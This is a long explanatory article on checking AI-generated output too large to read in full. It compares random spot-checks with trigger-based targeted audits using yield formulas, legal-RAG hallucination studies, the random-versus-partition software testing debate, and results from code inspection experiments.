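# Designing Verification Around Failure Mechanisms Instead of Random Samples of Output

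## Two ways to check AI output that is too large to read in full

Organisations that use large language models have to decide how much of the output, and which parts, a person will check before anyone relies on it. Reading everything is the safest policy, but it is usually the first to be abandoned, because a model can draft answers, summaries or computer code around the clock while the number of lawyers or engineers able to judge the result stays about the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an InfoQ report that AI agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed changes to the company's software) every week. The figure does not show how closely anyone reads them.

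*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between the rate at which a system generates decisions that need approval (G) and the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them (H). While G is at or below H, reviewers can engage with each decision. As G rises past H, they have less time for each one, and once G is far larger, they still approve decisions but rely on surface signals.

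An organisation that cannot read all of its AI output can skim everything or check a smaller number of outputs properly. There are two main ways to pick that smaller number. A *random spot-check* is a review of outputs drawn by chance, each equally likely to be selected. A *targeted audit* concentrates on outputs produced under a condition believed to cause errors, such as a very long input or a missing source document.

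### Where the output comes from and what counts as an error

A language model produces text by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next and adding one. Nothing in that procedure guarantees that the result is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess when uncertain because training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance. They asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Each date looked plausible, so a reviewer cannot spot such errors by tone.

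Many systems therefore add a retrieval step, an approach usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, so the model can use them to answer. This introduces a new way to fail, since the search may miss the right passage.

An *output* is one unit of what the system delivers, at the size reviewers will judge, such as one answer to a legal question or one pull request. The choice of unit changes the error rate a great deal. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight legal AI systems on questions about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a national civil code. One system paired a keyword search with the model GPT-5. About 1.5% of the individual claims in its GDPR answers were unsupported or wrong, but 20.1%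 of those answers contained at least one such claim, because the average answer made about 18 claims.

An *error* is an output that fails a standard the reviewers set beforehand. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a test of legal research tools, offers a usable standard by defining an accurate answer as one that is substantively correct "with no incorrect elements". By that standard, a good memo with one false date is an error. Reviewers also have to decide how the standard treats claims that the sources neither support nor contradict. For another of the systems that Das and colleagues measured, 36.2% of the GDPR answers were errors if unsupported claims counted, and 5.3% were errors if only contradicted claims counted.

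An apparent error also needs confirming. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, compared a statutory research tool with a survey of state unemployment law that US Department of Labor attorneys had compiled by hand. The tool seemed to be right 83% of the time. When the researchers checked the statutes, they found that many of the apparent errors were provisions the attorneys had missed. Counting these as correct raised the tool's measured accuracy to 92%.

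### Mechanisms and triggers

A *failure mechanism* is the process that leads a system to produce a certain kind of error. One such mechanism affects facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn a spelling rule from many examples, but it cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Another mechanism is a *retrieval gap*, in which the documents fetched for the model lack what it needs to answer the question. Afane and colleagues separate such retrieval failures from reasoning errors, such as misreading an exception in a statute. A reader of the finished answer may be unable to tell whether retrieval or reasoning failed.

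A *trigger* is an observable condition of an input or output under which a failure mechanism tends to operate. Reviewers can't see the mechanism itself, but a person or a simple program must be able to detect the trigger before anyone knows whether the output is right. A rarely mentioned name in the question is a trigger for the birthday kind of failure. Another trigger is a false premise, as when a user asks for the deadline of a filing that the law does not require and the model supplies a deadline instead of correcting the user. Das and colleagues found high error rates on false-premise questions in a set of 142 questions that legal experts wrote by hand. Their main benchmark had only 13 such questions among 317, too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

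### Four numbers for comparing audits

The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that contain an error. If 30 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, the base rate is 3%. In the legal study, the base rate for the eight systems ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%, depending on the system and the body of law.

*Lift* is the error rate among outputs with a trigger, divided by the base rate. For example, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool that reads clinical notes and extracts patients' social circumstances, such as housing or substance use, in 28 categories. Across 2,268 comparisons, the tool agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, but only 58% of the time in the worst category. If every disagreement counts as an error, the base rate is 12% and the error rate in the worst category is 42%, so membership of that category has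 a lift of 3.5.

A lift of 1 means that the trigger does not help find errors, and plausible triggers, such as low stated confidence, can come close to that. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) had models state their confidence in each item they produced. When the models summarised real financial filings, their stated confidence separated right items from wrong ones with a score of 0.520, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

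*Yield* is the number of confirmed errors found per hour of review, or per item if a study did not record time. A reviewer who reads 30 outputs in three hours and confirms six errors has a yield of two per hour, or 0.2 per item. The two measures can rank audits differently because suspicious outputs may take longer to check. Much of the published research counts only items. The *review budget* is likewise either the number of hours reviewers can spend or the number of items they can check.

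*Recall* is the share of all errors that the review finds. If 1,000 outputs contain 30 errors and the reviewers find six, recall is 20%. (In legal document review, the word means the share of all relevant documents found.) An audit can have a high yield but low recall if reviewers work quickly through one error-prone part of the output and skip the rest.

### The same output under each kind of audit

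To spot-check a month of answers from a legal research tool, someone lists all the answers, a computer picks some at random, and reviewers check each one against the statutes and cases. Reviewers may not swap a tedious answer for a pleasant one, because every answer must have the same chance of selection. The share of errors in the sample is an estimate of the base rate, which is the share of errors in the whole month's answers.

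A targeted audit of the same month starts from a suspicion about how the tool fails. The reviewers pick a trigger, such as the search step returning no document from the right jurisdiction. A program marks every answer where that happened, and the reviewers focus on those answers. If their suspicion is wrong, they may find no more errors than they would in a random sample. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a case in which targeted prompts found no more confirmed errors than a matched uniform sample.

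Financial auditors face the same choice with invoices and payments. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, they can select all items, specific items, or a sample. The specific items may be suspicious, unusual, prone to risk, or have a history of error, criteria that are close to a list of triggers. The FRC, the UK's Financial Reporting Council, names the same three means of selection. PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives the cost and time of examining all the data as the reason for accepting a sample.

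### Finding errors and measuring them

Someone who commissions an audit may want to know where the errors are, so they can correct them, or how many there are, so they can decide whether the system is fit for use. A sample that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other.

A targeted audit can't establish the overall error rate, because reviewers choose outputs that look bad. If a quarter of the outputs they marked are wrong, the rate across all outputs could still be 20% or 2%. For this reason, the PCAOB forbids auditors to project results from specifically selected items to the whole population. Zhou and colleagues likewise point out that when an auditor picks each test case based on earlier results, the tests can prove that a weak spot exists but cannot establish average performance. Passing a targeted test also doesn't certify that a system is sound, since the auditor may have looked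 in the wrong places.

A random sample has the opposite weakness, in that it can estimate the error rate but is an inefficient way to find errors to correct. If 2% of outputs contain errors, a random sample of 500 will include about ten of them. That is enough to estimate the rate at somewhere around 1% to 4%, but reviewers have to read some 490 sound outputs to find the ten bad ones.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compares how well different methods of selecting 200 items find failures and estimate a model's accuracy. The models tested classify code rather than write text, and one task is to decide whether two pieces of code do the same job. On that task, a random sample found about 41 failures, and its accuracy estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points. A method called RHCS, which is more likely to select items with warning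 signs such as low model confidence, found between 71 and 97 failures, depending on the sign. However, its accuracy estimates were off by 8.5 to 11.3 points, even though its formula corrects for the unequal chances of selection. A third method, KCenterHT, spreads the sample over the whole range of warning scores. Its estimates were off by only about two points, and it found roughly as many failures as the random sample.

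The conflict usually occurs, but not always. In the same experiment, one combination of method and warning sign beat the random draw on both counts, finding about 58 failures and giving an estimate that was off by 1.9 points. On another task, finding maintenance problems in code, the same combination again found more failures than the random draw, but its estimate was off by 9.3 points, compared with 3.4 for the random draw. An organisation could not have known in advance which result it would get.

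### When checking everything is possible

Some checks can be automated effectively and applied to every item, so nobody needs to choose a sample. The PCAOB lists such procedures among the situations that suit a 100% examination. For AI output, the clearest case is a quotation, because a program can search the source document for the quoted words. Ahuja ran this test on models that cited passages from real public filings. In two kinds of task, on average about 93% and 92% of the cited passages occurred in the filing. The remaining 7% or 8% were candidates for correction, and no person had to read anything to find them.

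Even here, people still have work to do. Ahuja found that 20% of the apparent citation failures came from converting the filings to another file format, not from the models. A passage can also exist in the source without supporting the claim that cites it, so a reader has to judge whether it does. Running low-effort checks on everything leaves less for people to review, and they can then choose between a random spot-check and a targeted audit for the rest.

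### A running example

The calculations from here on use a hypothetical legal research assistant. It gives 10,000 answers a month, and 4% of them, or 400, are wrong. Its reviewers have 100 hours a month. An ordinary check takes 6 minutes, so checking every answer would take 1,000 hours. A trigger marks 1,500 answers, and errors are much more common among those than among the rest.

| Invented example, one month | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
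|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 1,500 | 240 | 16% |
| Without the trigger | 8,500 | 160 | about 1.9% |
| All answers | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

The example is easier than a real audit in several ways. Its base rate of 4% is lower than any that Das and colleagues measured for whole answers, although the systems they tested used GPT-5 and older models. Real reviewers would not have the table, since part of an audit's purpose is to fill in its error columns. The example also treats all errors as equally worth catching, whereas *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on the chance that the output is wrong, the error's impact, and what a reviewer can do about it.

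The six-minute figure is for an ordinary check. Checking an answer with the trigger may well take longer, and if it takes long enough, the targeted audit will no longer find more errors per hour.

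## Calculating when a targeted audit finds more errors per hour

An audit that uses a high-lift trigger can still find fewer errors per hour than a random draw, because choosing the trigger and writing the program that marks the answers takes hours that reviewers could have spent checking. Each marked answer may also take longer to check. A short calculation shows whether the higher error rate makes up for the extra time.

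### The yield formula

Suppose that reviewers have H hours. For a random spot-check, let t be the hours that each check takes and p the base rate. The reviewers get through H/t outputs, so on average they find this many errors:

(H / t) × p

For a targeted audit, let S be the hours of set-up, t′ the hours per targeted check, and p′ the error rate among outputs with the trigger. The reviewers have H − S hours left for checking, and on average they find:

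((H − S) / t′) × p′

In the running example, the reviewers have 100 hours, an ordinary check takes 6 minutes and the base rate is 4%. With a random spot-check, they cover 1,000 answers and find 40 errors. Suppose the targeted audit takes 10 hours to set up and 9 minutes per answer. The remaining 90 hours are enough for 600 answers, 16% of which are wrong, so the reviewers find 96 errors.

The targeted audit finds 2.4 times as many errors in the same 100 hours. It finds four times as many per answer checked (0.16 against 0.04). A study that recorded only the number of answers checked would overstate the gain here, because it would leave out the set-up time and the slower checks.

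Comparing the two formulas gives a general rule. The targeted audit finds more errors when:

p′ / p > (t′ / t) × (H / (H − S))

The left side is the lift. The right side multiplies two ratios: the time for a targeted check divided by the time for an ordinary one, and the whole budget divided by the hours left after set-up. In the example, the right side is 1.5 × 1.11, or about 1.67. Any trigger with a lift above 1.67 is worth using, and the trigger in the example has a lift of 4.

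*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) reaches much the same rule for software. It compares tests aimed at suspected bugs with ordinary tests, whose inputs are drawn in the same proportions as in normal use. For a program with one rare problem, it finds that the aimed tests do better when d × T_D is greater than q × T_R, where d and q are the chances that one aimed test and one ordinary test hit the problem, and T_D and T_R are the numbers of tests that the same budget buys. In the running example, this means comparing 0.16 × 600 with 0.04 × 1,000.

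### Break-even points

The table changes one quantity at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Quantity | Value in the example | A random spot-check finds more errors if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with the trigger (p′) | 16% | below about 6.7% |
| Time per targeted check (t′) | 9 minutes | above 21.6 minutes |
| Set-up time (S) | 10 hours | above 62.5 hours |
| Review budget (H) | 100 hours | below 16 hours |

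Reviewers can usually estimate the times in advance, but they can only guess p′ until they have checked some marked answers. If the trigger doesn't predict errors, 4% of marked answers are wrong, the same rate as for all the others. The 600 targeted checks then find 24 errors, 16 fewer than a random spot-check would.

Reviewers don't need to be sure that a trigger works, because a good trigger gains more than a worthless one loses. Suppose they think the error rate among marked answers is either 16% or 4%. The targeted audit finds more errors per hour on average if they put the chance of 16% above about 22%.

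The formula applies only until reviewers have checked all 1,500 marked answers, which would take 225 hours on top of the set-up. The unmarked answers have an error rate of about 1.9%, so reviewers would then find 0.19 errors per hour, less than half the rate of the random spot-check. Reviewers may be able to reuse the trigger, though. If a second month needs no new set-up, they would find about 107 errors in the same 100 hours.

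The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they read, which experiments with human inspectors would have to test. If reviewers miss the same share of errors in both audits, both totals shrink by the same proportion and the comparison doesn't change. If errors in marked answers are harder to spot, p′ must be lowered to the rate of errors that reviewers would confirm.

### The debate over random and partition testing

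Software engineers have argued over a similar choice since the late 1970s. In *random testing*, they run a program on inputs drawn by chance from all possible inputs. In *partition testing*, they divide the possible inputs into groups and try at least one from each. A group might contain all the inputs that use a certain feature, or all those a programmer is worried about. Partition testing resembles a targeted audit when engineers run extra tests on the suspicious groups.

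Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute over random testing to two textbooks. In 1978, Thayer and colleagues recommended it for the final check of a program, and a year later Myers called it probably the poorest method. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared random and partition testing in simulations and surprised many people by finding that partition testing was only slightly better.

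*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) describes and repeats the simulation. The simulated programs had 25 or 50 groups of inputs, and partition testing ran one test in each group. Each group had a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%; otherwise, its failure rate was below 4.9%. In this simulation, 32 random tests were as likely to find at least one failure as 25 partition tests, even though the conditions should favor partition testing, since a single test nearly always exposes a group with the high failure rate. Random testing would therefore take less time to achieve the same chance of finding a failure if each partition test took over 28% longer than a random test, including its share of the time spent defining the groups.

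Hamlet and Taylor suspected that the choice of settings had produced this result, so they varied the number of groups, the number of tests and the failure rates. With the same number of tests, random testing was always at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find at least one failure. When they reran one of the original cases, partition testing found a failure 75% of the time and random testing 66%.

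They then looked for conditions that would give partition testing a clear advantage. Making the groups more uniform, so that the inputs in each one mostly succeeded or failed together, had little effect. The gap widened when random inputs seldom landed in the failure-prone groups, reaching as much as 71% for partition testing against 48% for random testing.

The results also depended on how likely the suspected groups were to fail. One simulation had 24 groups that random tests tended to miss. For programs with low overall failure rates, partition testing was clearly better if each of those groups had at least a 1% chance that all its inputs would fail. When that chance was 0.1%, random testing was significantly better, because most of the partition tests went to groups with no failures.

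Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing helps only when it concentrates tests where failures are likely. A few groups with failure rates far above average help more than many neatly defined groups with ordinary rates. In an audit, sorting outputs by topic or department therefore achieves little unless some categories have a high lift.

Suspicion testing concentrates on the parts of a program most likely to be faulty. Warning signs include code by the least experienced programmer, code with a history of failure, late design changes and anything that makes a designer uneasy. A tester might run five times as many random tests on a suspicious routine as on an ordinary one. This is very similar to a targeted audit with a list of triggers.

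### Two tests on 100 inputs

In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) used algebra instead of simulation. If a share θ of all inputs causes a failure, then n random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. In partition testing, each test's chance of missing is 1 minus the failure rate of the group it comes from, and the probability of finding at least one failure is 1 minus the product of those chances. Both calculations allow a tester to draw the same input twice.

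The results depend heavily on the groups, as a small example shows. A program has 100 possible inputs, 8 of which cause a failure, and a tester can run two tests. In every row of the table except the first, the tester runs one test in each group.

| How the tester divides the inputs | Chance of finding at least one failure |
|---|---|
| No division (random testing) | 15.4% |
| 2 inputs with no failures, 98 with 8 failures | 8.2% |
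| 50 inputs with 4 failures, 50 with 4 failures | 15.4% |
| 50 inputs with 8 failures, 50 with none | 16% |
| 8 inputs that all fail, 92 with no failures | 100% |

In the 8.2% case, one of the two tests goes to a tiny group that contains no failures. In the last row, the division isolates the failures exactly, so one test is enough. In practice, testers rarely know which row applies.

Weyuker and Jeng found that if all groups are the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. The two rows with groups of 50 illustrate this.

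Chen and Yu later extended the result to groups of different sizes. Partition testing is never worse than random testing if each group gets tests in proportion to its size, a method they call *proportional sampling*. They also proved that no other allocation guarantees this for every program.

The guarantee holds because an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The logarithm of the chance that all n tests miss is the sum of log(1 − θᵢ) over the tests, where θᵢ is the failure rate in test i's group. When the allocation is proportional, the average of 1 − θᵢ over the tests is exactly 1 − θ, the success rate of the whole program. The sum is therefore at most n log(1 − θ), so the chance that all the tests miss is at most (1 − θ)ⁿ, the figure for random testing.

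However, the guarantee applies only to finding at least one failure. Proportional sampling finds the same average number of failures as random testing, so it doesn't improve yield. In the running example, 1,000 ordinary checks allocated in proportion would include 150 marked answers and 850 unmarked ones. Reviewers would find 24 errors in the first group and 16 in the second, for a total of 40, the same as in a random spot-check.

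### Using partial or uncertain knowledge

To raise the yield, reviewers have to sample disproportionately from the groups where errors are more common. Chan, Chen and Tse showed in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* (1997) that reviewers can do this by ranking the groups by error rate, without knowing the rates themselves. Moving tests from a lower-ranked group to a higher-ranked one never reduces the chance of finding a failure.

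In Chan and colleagues' example, a program's inputs fall into groups of 64 and 36, and there are ten tests. Proportional sampling would assign 6.4 tests to the first group and 3.6 to the second, so the tester must choose between a 6–4 and a 7–3 split. If the larger group is more likely to fail, 7–3 is better. They suggest ranking groups by the complexity of the function each one exercises or by past failures.

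Chan and colleagues advise against giving every test to the worst group, even though this logic implies it. A program usually has several faults, and some will cause failures only in other groups. In the running example, 160 of the 400 errors are in answers without the trigger, and a purely targeted audit would find none of those 160.

Sometimes reviewers can't rank the groups by failure rate. In 1999 Gutjahr studied this situation by treating each group's failure rate as an unknown quantity with the same expected value. Chen and colleagues report that, if the rates are independent, partition testing with k groups can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure.

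Suppose there are ten groups of inputs, one of which contains nearly all the inputs. Each group independently has a 1% chance of failing on every input and otherwise works perfectly. Ten random tests will almost always land in the large group, so they find a failure only about 1% of the time. One test in each group finds a failure about 9.6% of the time. The two methods would do equally well if the groups were known to have the same failure rate. Testing every group has the advantage here because we don't know which groups fail, and random testing checks little beyond the largest one.

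Both methods still produce the same average number of failing tests, 0.1. Random testing usually finds nothing but occasionally finds the same problem ten times, whereas partition testing has ten separate chances to find a problem. Spreading an audit's checks across different kinds of output is therefore a sensible way to discover new failure mechanisms, though it doesn't by itself find more errors per hour.

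### How much a systematic test may cost

Most of this theory assumes that each method runs the same number of tests, and ignores what a test costs. Ntafos, who had worked on the 1984 simulations, pointed this out in 1998. In simulations of proportional sampling, going from 100 tests to 4,000 raised the chance of finding a failure only from 93% to 99.95%, and Ntafos thought the extra tests made no economic sense. Chen and colleagues replied that it is hard for any method to improve on 93%, and that the difference might matter a great deal in safety-critical software. They agreed that cost matters but said it was hard to measure.

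*A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) compares random and systematic testing by accounting for the time each test takes, although this is a computer's time, not a reviewer's. In its model, a program's inputs fall into groups, and in each group either every input reveals the same error or none does. A random test takes one unit of time but may land in a group that an earlier test has already covered. A systematic test takes c units, because a computer must first analyse the program, but it always lands in a new group.

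The first question is which method reaches a given level of confidence, x, sooner. Here, 90% confidence means that the groups tested so far contain 90% of all possible inputs, which is different from confidence in the statistical sense. Suppose there are 100 groups of equal size, and a random test takes one unit of time while a systematic test takes two. After 80 units, systematic testing has covered 40% of the inputs and random testing about 55%. Random testing then slows down as more of its tests fall in groups it has already tested, and systematic testing catches up after 160 units, when both have covered about 80%.

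For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul prove an upper limit on c:

c ≤ 1 / (e × x × (1 − x))

Here e is the constant 2.718. At 90% confidence, the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one may take at most about 41. If it takes longer, random testing should reach 90% confidence first, even though the systematic method never wastes a test.

A systematic method that stays under the limit can still be less efficient than random testing. With groups of equal size, the true break-even at 90% confidence is about 26 milliseconds per test. At 99% confidence, the formula allows a systematic test to take 37 times as long as a random one, but in Böhme and Paul's simulations the real limit was never above 7 times.

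The two methods can also be compared by how many errors each finds in a fixed time. In an example with 1,000 equal groups, 15 of them faulty, a systematic test again takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, systematic testing has found 6 errors on average and random testing about 8. Both have found 12 after 1,600 units, and systematic testing stays ahead after that.

The size of the faulty groups can change this result. When Böhme and Paul simulated a program with a few huge groups and many tiny ones, random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. Each systematic test could take up to 100 times as long as a random one, and systematic testing would still find at least as many errors in the same total time. Slow, targeted checks can therefore be worthwhile if the errors occur under rare conditions that a random draw almost never reaches.

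These results assume that the program has a finite set of inputs, that an input that fails once always fails, and that random tests draw every input with equal probability. They also assume that the systematic method takes the same time for every test, knows the exact boundaries of the groups and chooses the next group at random. Böhme and Paul say that real methods are less effective than this ideal, so the longest they can spend on each test and still find more errors per hour than random testing is probably shorter.

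Unlike a targeted audit, the model also assumes that nobody knows beforehand which groups contain errors. Its systematic method has no lift, and its only advantage is that it avoids repetition. A reviewer with a good trigger does have lift, so the 41-millisecond figure doesn't translate into a limit on minutes per answer. The yield formula is the right way to calculate that limit.

Their practical proposal, a hybrid strategy, is easier to transfer. It begins with random testing, while almost every test covers something new, then switches to systematic testing. A program records how long each new discovery takes, predicts the wait for the next one, and switches when that wait exceeds the time a systematic test takes. With groups of equal size and a systematic test that takes twice as long as a random one, this happens once random testing has covered half the groups. In 24,000 simulation runs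 comparing the three strategies, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the other two, and usually outdid both.

Reviewers could follow the same order in an audit, starting with a random spot-check, noting which failure mechanisms appear, and moving to targeted checks when new mechanisms become rare. This reason for switching applies only when the goal is to find new mechanisms. If every wrong answer counts separately, as in the running example, the yield of a random spot-check stays roughly constant.

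### Finding many errors without improving reliability

Frankl and colleagues object to judging tests by the number of failures they find, because users care how often the program fails after developers fix what the tests found. If targeted tests keep turning up problems that almost never occur in practice, the testers look productive but the program hardly improves. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

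They illustrate it with a program that has one large problem and five small ones. The large one causes a failure in 1% of uses and each small one in 0.1%, so the program fails 1.5% of the time. The goal is to reduce this to 1% or less, which requires fixing either the large problem or all five small ones. The testers can run six tests, either chosen at random to follow normal use or targeted, with one for each suspected area. The targeted test for the large problem has only a 1% chance of finding it.

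| Six tests | Finds at least one failure | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Random, following normal use | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Targeted, certain to find each small problem | 100% | 100% |
| Targeted, 70% likely to find each small problem | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Targeted, 50% likely to find each small problem | 96.9% | 4.1% |

The testers in the last row have very good intuition: half their guesses about the small problems are right. They are about 11 times as likely as random testers to find something, but less likely to reach the goal. On average, they still leave the program slightly more reliable, with a failure rate of 1.24% compared with 1.44% for random testers. The choice therefore also depends on whether the developers care about the average or about reaching a fixed standard.

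The objection is weaker against an audit that corrects outputs one by one. Software testers invent inputs that users may never enter, whereas an audit checks answers the system has already given to real questions. If reviewers correct 96 wrong answers, they remove 96 real errors, compared with only 40 for a random spot-check.

When an organisation uses the findings to repair the system, the number of errors a trigger accounts for in normal use matters as well as its yield. Suppose another trigger in the running example marks just 50 answers a month, 40 of them wrong. With the same set-up and checking times, auditing all 50 takes 17.5 hours and finds about 2.3 errors per hour, more than twice the yield of the original trigger. But repairing the mechanism behind it would lower the base rate only from 4% to 3.6%, while repairing the one behind the original trigger could lower it to as little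 as 1.6%.

Errors also differ in the harm they do, which Frankl and colleagues deliberately leave out. Chen and colleagues describe a rule from a 1993 paper by Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos that accounts for harm. It allocates tests to each group of inputs in proportion to the harm a failure there would do multiplied by how often those inputs occur. The rule is meant to put an upper limit on the expected harm from failures when the tests find none, so it doesn't maximise the number of errors found.

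Frankl and colleagues still see a use for targeted testing, which works well when testers can tell which problems are likely to be large. It is also the only realistic way to find failures so rare that ordinary use would almost never reveal them, though it can't prove that none remain. They recommend that organisations measure their testers' intuition by comparing the results of targeted and random tests, because testers are poor judges of their own skill.

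Which method is better can also change as testing continues. In another of their examples, a program has one large problem, which targeted tests find easily, and 19 small ones that they almost always miss. After 400 tests, targeted testing leaves the program with a failure rate of 0.226%, against 0.250% for random testing. The failure rates are equal after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, random testing has reduced the rate to 0.07%, while targeted testing has only reduced it to 0.19% because it has already found the one problem it finds easily.

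## What software inspection and testing experiments found

The yield formula assumes that reviewers recognise every error they read. Software engineers have tested this for decades by giving people documents with known defects, counting how many they find and often timing them. In the experiments below, reviewers missed from about a fifth to more than four fifths of the defects, and the share they missed depended partly on what the researchers told them to look for.

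Most of these experiments compare two ways of reading the same document, so they show what happens when reviewers focus on certain kinds of error in material someone else has chosen. They don't compare a targeted audit with a random spot-check.

### Giving each reviewer one class of defect

Porter, Votta and Basili ran an early experiment of this kind with 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated it with 18 professional developers at the telecommunications company Lucent. Teams of three inspected two requirements specifications (descriptions of what a program must do). One, for a water-level monitor, had 42 known faults, and the other, for a car's cruise control, had 26. The researchers didn't plant any of the faults.

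Each team inspected a document using one of three methods. *Ad hoc* readers had only a list of fault types. *Checklist* readers had detailed questions, such as whether all the interfaces were clearly defined. *Scenario* readers each had a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions. Everyone had up to two hours to read, and each team then had up to two hours to agree on a list of faults.

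Professional teams with scenarios found 38% of the faults on average, compared with 21% for the other two methods combined. For students, the figures were 51% and 35%. The study limited reading time but did not report how many faults were found per hour. If all the professionals used their full two hours, those with scenarios found about 80% more faults per hour, not counting the time the researchers spent writing the scenarios.

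The checklist didn't help. Professionals who used it found 17% of the faults in one document and 15% in the other, while ad hoc readers found 24% and 27%. Both the checklist and the scenarios specified what to look for, but only the scenarios specified how to look and divided the work among the team.

Porter and Votta estimated that the three scenarios covered fewer than half of the known faults. Student teams found 51%, so they must have noticed some faults outside their assigned classes even while concentrating on those classes.

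The professional result comes from only four inspections per method. Any team that used scenarios on its first document also had to use them on its second, because the researchers feared that people could not forget the procedure. They could not rule out that the teams that used only scenarios were simply better.

Other researchers got mixed results. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, used the original researchers' materials and reported partly different results, as well as difficulties caused by differences in culture and skills. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, mention two student experiments that did not confirm the advantage of scenarios. The researchers who ran them suggested that their students lacked experience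 and had too much to learn at once. A later analysis of five such experiments favored scenarios overall, but its estimate of the benefit's size was very uncertain.

### Perspective-based reading at Bosch

In *perspective-based reading*, each inspector reads a document from the viewpoint of someone who will use it. Laitenberger and colleagues compared it with checklist reading in a training course for 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. They ran the study once and repeated it twice, with 20 different people each time. They call it a quasi-experiment because work schedules, rather than random assignment, determined who trained together.

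The developers worked in pairs on real Bosch code of 375 to 915 lines. An experienced colleague had inserted typical defects into the code, and each module had 8 to 16 known defects. Every pair used both checklist reading and perspective-based reading, on different modules and with no time limit. In checklist reading, both inspectors answered the same 27 questions. In perspective-based reading, one inspector acted as a code analyst, writing down what each function did and comparing it with the specification. The other acted as a tester, devising test cases and working through them by hand.

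Pairs found between 58% and 78% of the defects on average, depending on the run and the method. The table gives the differences between the methods. The gains and savings follow from the effect sizes that Laitenberger and colleagues published.

| Bosch study | First run | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time per person, checklist | 115 min | 119 min | 168 min |
| Reading time per person, perspective | 146 min | 133 min | 151 min |
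| Extra defects found with perspectives (percentage points) | about 13 | about 9 | about 15 |
| Person-minutes saved per defect, including the meeting | about 18 | about 24 | about 7 |
| p-value for the saving | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. In the first two runs, perspective readers took longer but found enough extra defects to make up for the extra time. They also spent less meeting time per defect, perhaps because they understood the code better and could explain the defects they had found.

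The combined evidence that perspectives saved time at Bosch is weaker than reported. Laitenberger and colleagues pooled the p-values from the three runs and reported 0.00012. That matches a calculation with two degrees of freedom, but the method they describe requires six, two for each run, which gives about 0.006. This is still good evidence, though all three runs involved the same company, trainer and researchers.

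### Student experiments that disagreed

Sabaliauskaite got a different result at Osaka University in *Investigating Defect Detection in Object-Oriented Design and Cost-Effectiveness of Software Inspection* (2004). In the first of two experiments, 59 students inspected design diagrams for a seminar-booking system or a hospital system, each with 15 planted defects. Checklist readers took 6.2 minutes per defect, compared with 10.2 for perspective readers. Both groups found about 70% of the defects in the diagrams they received, but perspective readers received only the diagrams relevant to their role, which contained six to nine of the 15 defects.

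The second experiment involved 54 students, who read alone and then met in teams of three. Perspective readers working alone again took much longer per defect, but teams did not differ significantly in the share of defects found or the time per defect. The figures for the hospital system, which had 14 defects, show how both results can be true.

| Osaka, second experiment, hospital system | Checklist | Perspective |
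|---|---|---|
| Minutes per defect for a person reading alone | 12.7 | 23.6 |
| Defects reported by three readers, counting repeats | about 20 | about 10 |
| Different defects among those reports | about 10.8 | 9.2 |
| Defects on the team's final list | about 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Person-minutes per defect for the whole team | 35.2 | 32.7 |

Three checklist readers often reported the same defect, so together they found fewer distinct defects than the sum of their individual counts, whereas perspective readers seldom overlapped. An organisation that has several people read the same output should therefore count distinct errors per person-hour. Dividing the work loses this advantage if only one person reads each output, because there is no overlap to avoid.

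Sabaliauskaite also cites Wohlin and colleagues, who compared 31 data sets from earlier inspection experiments and found checklists more effective than the alternatives. The Bosch result therefore can't be treated as a general rule. The two studies differ in many ways, including the participants' experience, the type of document and how much of it each person read, so it's hard to know which difference mattered.

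The experiments agree more closely about meetings. Lucent's professional teams first noticed 5% of the faults during the meeting, but left out 6.7% that a member had already found. The Osaka teams also lost more faults than they gained. Meetings can still help weed out false alarms, but in these experiments the hours spent on them did not increase the number of faults found.

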